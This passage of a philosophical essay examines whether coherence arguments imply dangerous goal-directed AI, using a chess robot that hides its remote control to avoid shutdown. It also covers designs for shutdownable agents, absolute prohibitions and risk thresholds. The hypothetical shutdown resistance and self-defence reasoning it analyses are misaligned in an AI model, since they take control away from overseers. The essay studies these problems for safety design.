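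Omohundro's conclusions about the chess robot therefore depend on its goal of playing as many games as possible, since more time and more computers allow it to play more. A robot that cares only about the proportion of its games that it wins satisfies the same axioms, but it has no general reason to resist being turned off. After winning its first game, it would even prefer to stop, because more games could lower its record from 100 per cent but not raise it. It might look for weak opponents, but it would not need vast amounts of electricity.

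The inference to dangerous behaviour needs a further premise about what counts as a consequence for the system. If only the resulting states of the world count, and more resources help the system reach the states it ranks higher, Omohundro is right to worry. If the consequences also include whether the system has lied or hurt someone, it can maximize expected utility and still refuse to do either, as in the earlier example of the surgeon who counts her own killings among the consequences.

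Shah argues only against the claim that intelligence implies goals of the dangerous kind. He treats whether people are likely to build systems with such goals as a separate question.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that his argument is technically sound but holds that it misses a connection. If it is useful to model a system as a maximizer, the system will seem goal-directed to us. Modeling the toy car this way is not useful, because its utility function is just a list of its responses, which we already knew. Modeling a strong chess program this way is useful, because we can predict that it will win without being able to predict a single move. When people say that an advanced system will maximize expected utility, they usually have in mind a short description like "it wins", and such descriptions tend to be about results.

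The other reply is that training would stop a system from caring about strange features of its own history, because developers score systems mostly by whether they complete their tasks, and a system that cared about such things would do badly. This seems right, and it gives us a good reason to expect AI systems to pursue results. But it is a prediction about what developers will reward, and they can also reward a system for how it gets its results. How well the system would then learn the rules is an open question that neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Hammond's can settle.

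*Revealed Rationality* (2026) concludes that a language model can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory while pursuing misaligned objectives. It reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy these axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals that nobody intended. This fits the prediction that coherence increases with capability. Omohundro expects advanced systems to follow Bayes' rule as well, but Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models don't apply it correctly, although they improve dramatically after targeted training on the predictions of a Bayesian model. These findings are about preferences and beliefs, so they leave open whether a model halfway through a task chooses as it would from a list of complete plans, which Hammond's conditions require.

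### An agent with no preference about when it stops

If a system's consequences and preferences are partly up to its designers, they can try to build one that avoids Omohundro's conclusions. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents whose preferences are deliberately incomplete. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between a short trajectory and a long one, so we can't represent it as maximizing the expected value of any utility function. An agent that always chose the long trajectory would seem to prefer it, so an agent without a preference should choose between lengths stochastically, or at random.

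Teaching a system not to resist shutdown requires specifying what counts as resisting, which is hard. A system that pleases its user and one that deceives her will both avoid shutdown, but only the second is resisting. The length of a trajectory is much easier to define.

Suppose a chess robot starts work at eight in the morning and plays one game an hour. There is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will turn it off at noon. Otherwise, it will play until eight in the evening. It can spend the first hour hiding the remote control, which lowers the chance of a noon shutdown to 1 per cent.

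| | Games if it stops at noon | Games if it stops in the evening | Chance of stopping at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the remote control alone | 4 | 12 | 50% |
| Hide it | 3 | 11 | 1% |

A robot that maximizes the expected number of games will hide the remote control, because this gives it 10.92 games on average instead of 8. The other robot has preferences only between trajectories of equal length, and these don't determine what it will do, since both plans could lead to either length. If it also compares plans separately for each length and ignores how likely each length is, leaving the remote control alone is better, because this gives 4 games instead of 3 if the robot stops at noon and 12 instead of 11 if it doesn't.

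The robot leaves the remote control alone because hiding it takes an hour. If hiding it took no time, the two plans would be equally good and the robot might do either. If hiding it saved time, the robot would hide it. So this design can prevent a system from giving something up to avoid shutdown, but it can't guarantee that the system will never interfere with shutdown.

Of the six agents who broke Hammond's conditions, this robot most resembles the person who may refuse a costly rescue but may not break a promise to do nothing. Her permissions are not transitive, and neither is the relation that describes the robot's choices. The robot may choose a short day with 4 games over a long day, and a long day over a short day with 5 games, but it will never choose a short day with 4 games over a short day with 5. In some decision trees, it must therefore break either the consequentialist axiom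 or consistency in subtrees, as the student with two offers did.

Like the student, the robot can lose something as a result. Suppose it can either commit to a short day with 5 games, or wait and choose later between a short day with 4 games and a long day. It may wait and then choose the short day with 4 games. It could avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has turned down, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal approach of this kind for AI agents. But if the robot follows that rule here, it has to choose the long day once it has waited. It then has a reason to keep running for the rest of that day, which its designers wanted to avoid.

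In this case the designers can't have a robot that both never wastes a game and never has a reason to prefer a long day. Most people would willingly give up one game of chess, but the lost game is a bigger problem if the robot has to keep this design through further training. Scoring the robot by the number of games it plays would penalize the lost game and reward longer days, and both would push it towards a complete ranking in which more chess is better.

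### Prohibitions on a system's own acts

Developers can forbid an AI system to do certain things instead of changing its goals. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping people make weapons that could cause mass casualties. These prohibitions restrict what the model itself may do, but they don't give it the goal of preventing other people from doing the same things.

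A system with such a rule resembles the surgeon who won't kill one patient to save five. If it could prevent two unrelated attacks by helping with one, it would refuse, and two attacks would happen instead of one. Like the surgeon, it violates the consequentialist axiom if the end points record only the number of attacks, but not if they also record whether it helped. In that second case, because the rule is absolute, the system violates only continuity, like the engineer who puts safety before any amount of money.

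This changes if the system can affect its own later behaviour. Suppose it learns that unless it breaks the rule today, its developers will retrain it into a system that breaks the rule twice next month. If its rule is "don't do this now", it refuses, even though it will then break the rule more often. It is then like the woman who won't kill one person now to avoid killing two later, and no description of the end points will make its choices satisfy the axiom.

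Developers have a good reason to accept this loss. A system that broke its rule whenever it predicted that doing so would prevent something worse would be only as reliable as its predictions. It might be wrong about the retraining, or about the attacks it was trying to prevent. Following a rule about what to do now doesn't depend on such predictions. This reason, unlike an appeal to the claims of today's victim, doesn't require developers to believe that constraints are part of morality, so even a moral consequentialist could decide to build a system that isn't consequentialist.

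Risk is also a problem for an absolute prohibition. Almost any answer to a question about chemistry has some tiny chance of helping someone make a weapon. If any chance were enough to forbid an answer, the system could hardly say anything about chemistry, so it needs a threshold. Suppose it answers ten million questions a day and accepts a one in a million chance of doing harm each time. It will do harm ten times a day on average, and almost certainly at least once. The agent who won't exceed a 5 per cent risk of killing an innocent person has the same problem. Keeping a running total of the risk wouldn't solve it, because the answer one person gets would then depend on what thousands of strangers asked earlier that day.

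Developers are in a better position than the agent with two skiers in front of her, because they can estimate the total harm in advance. They can decide how much harm is acceptable over a year and set a fixed limit for each answer accordingly. The system then applies that limit to every question, so its treatment of one person doesn't depend on the others. The developers have accepted some harm in return for useful answers, so the limit isn't really an absolute rule, but they have made the trade-off themselves instead of leaving it to the system.

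Whether following moral rules makes a system safe is a separate question. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can be moral or safe without being both, and that systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe.

A system that, like the engineer, cared above all about not causing a death itself would refuse to run an ambulance service, because ambulances sometimes hit people. Many more people would then die waiting for an ambulance. Ordinary morality allows people to defend themselves, and a system that applied this permission to itself might resist shutdown for moral reasons.

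Prohibitions also leave everything they don't mention to the system's other aims. A rule against injuring people would stop Omohundro's chess robot from injuring them, but the robot could still buy up computers and electricity until there was little left for anyone else. A robot with no preference about how long it runs wouldn't mind being turned off, but it could still injure people before then. The two designs address different dangers, so a developer worried about both would have reason to combine them.
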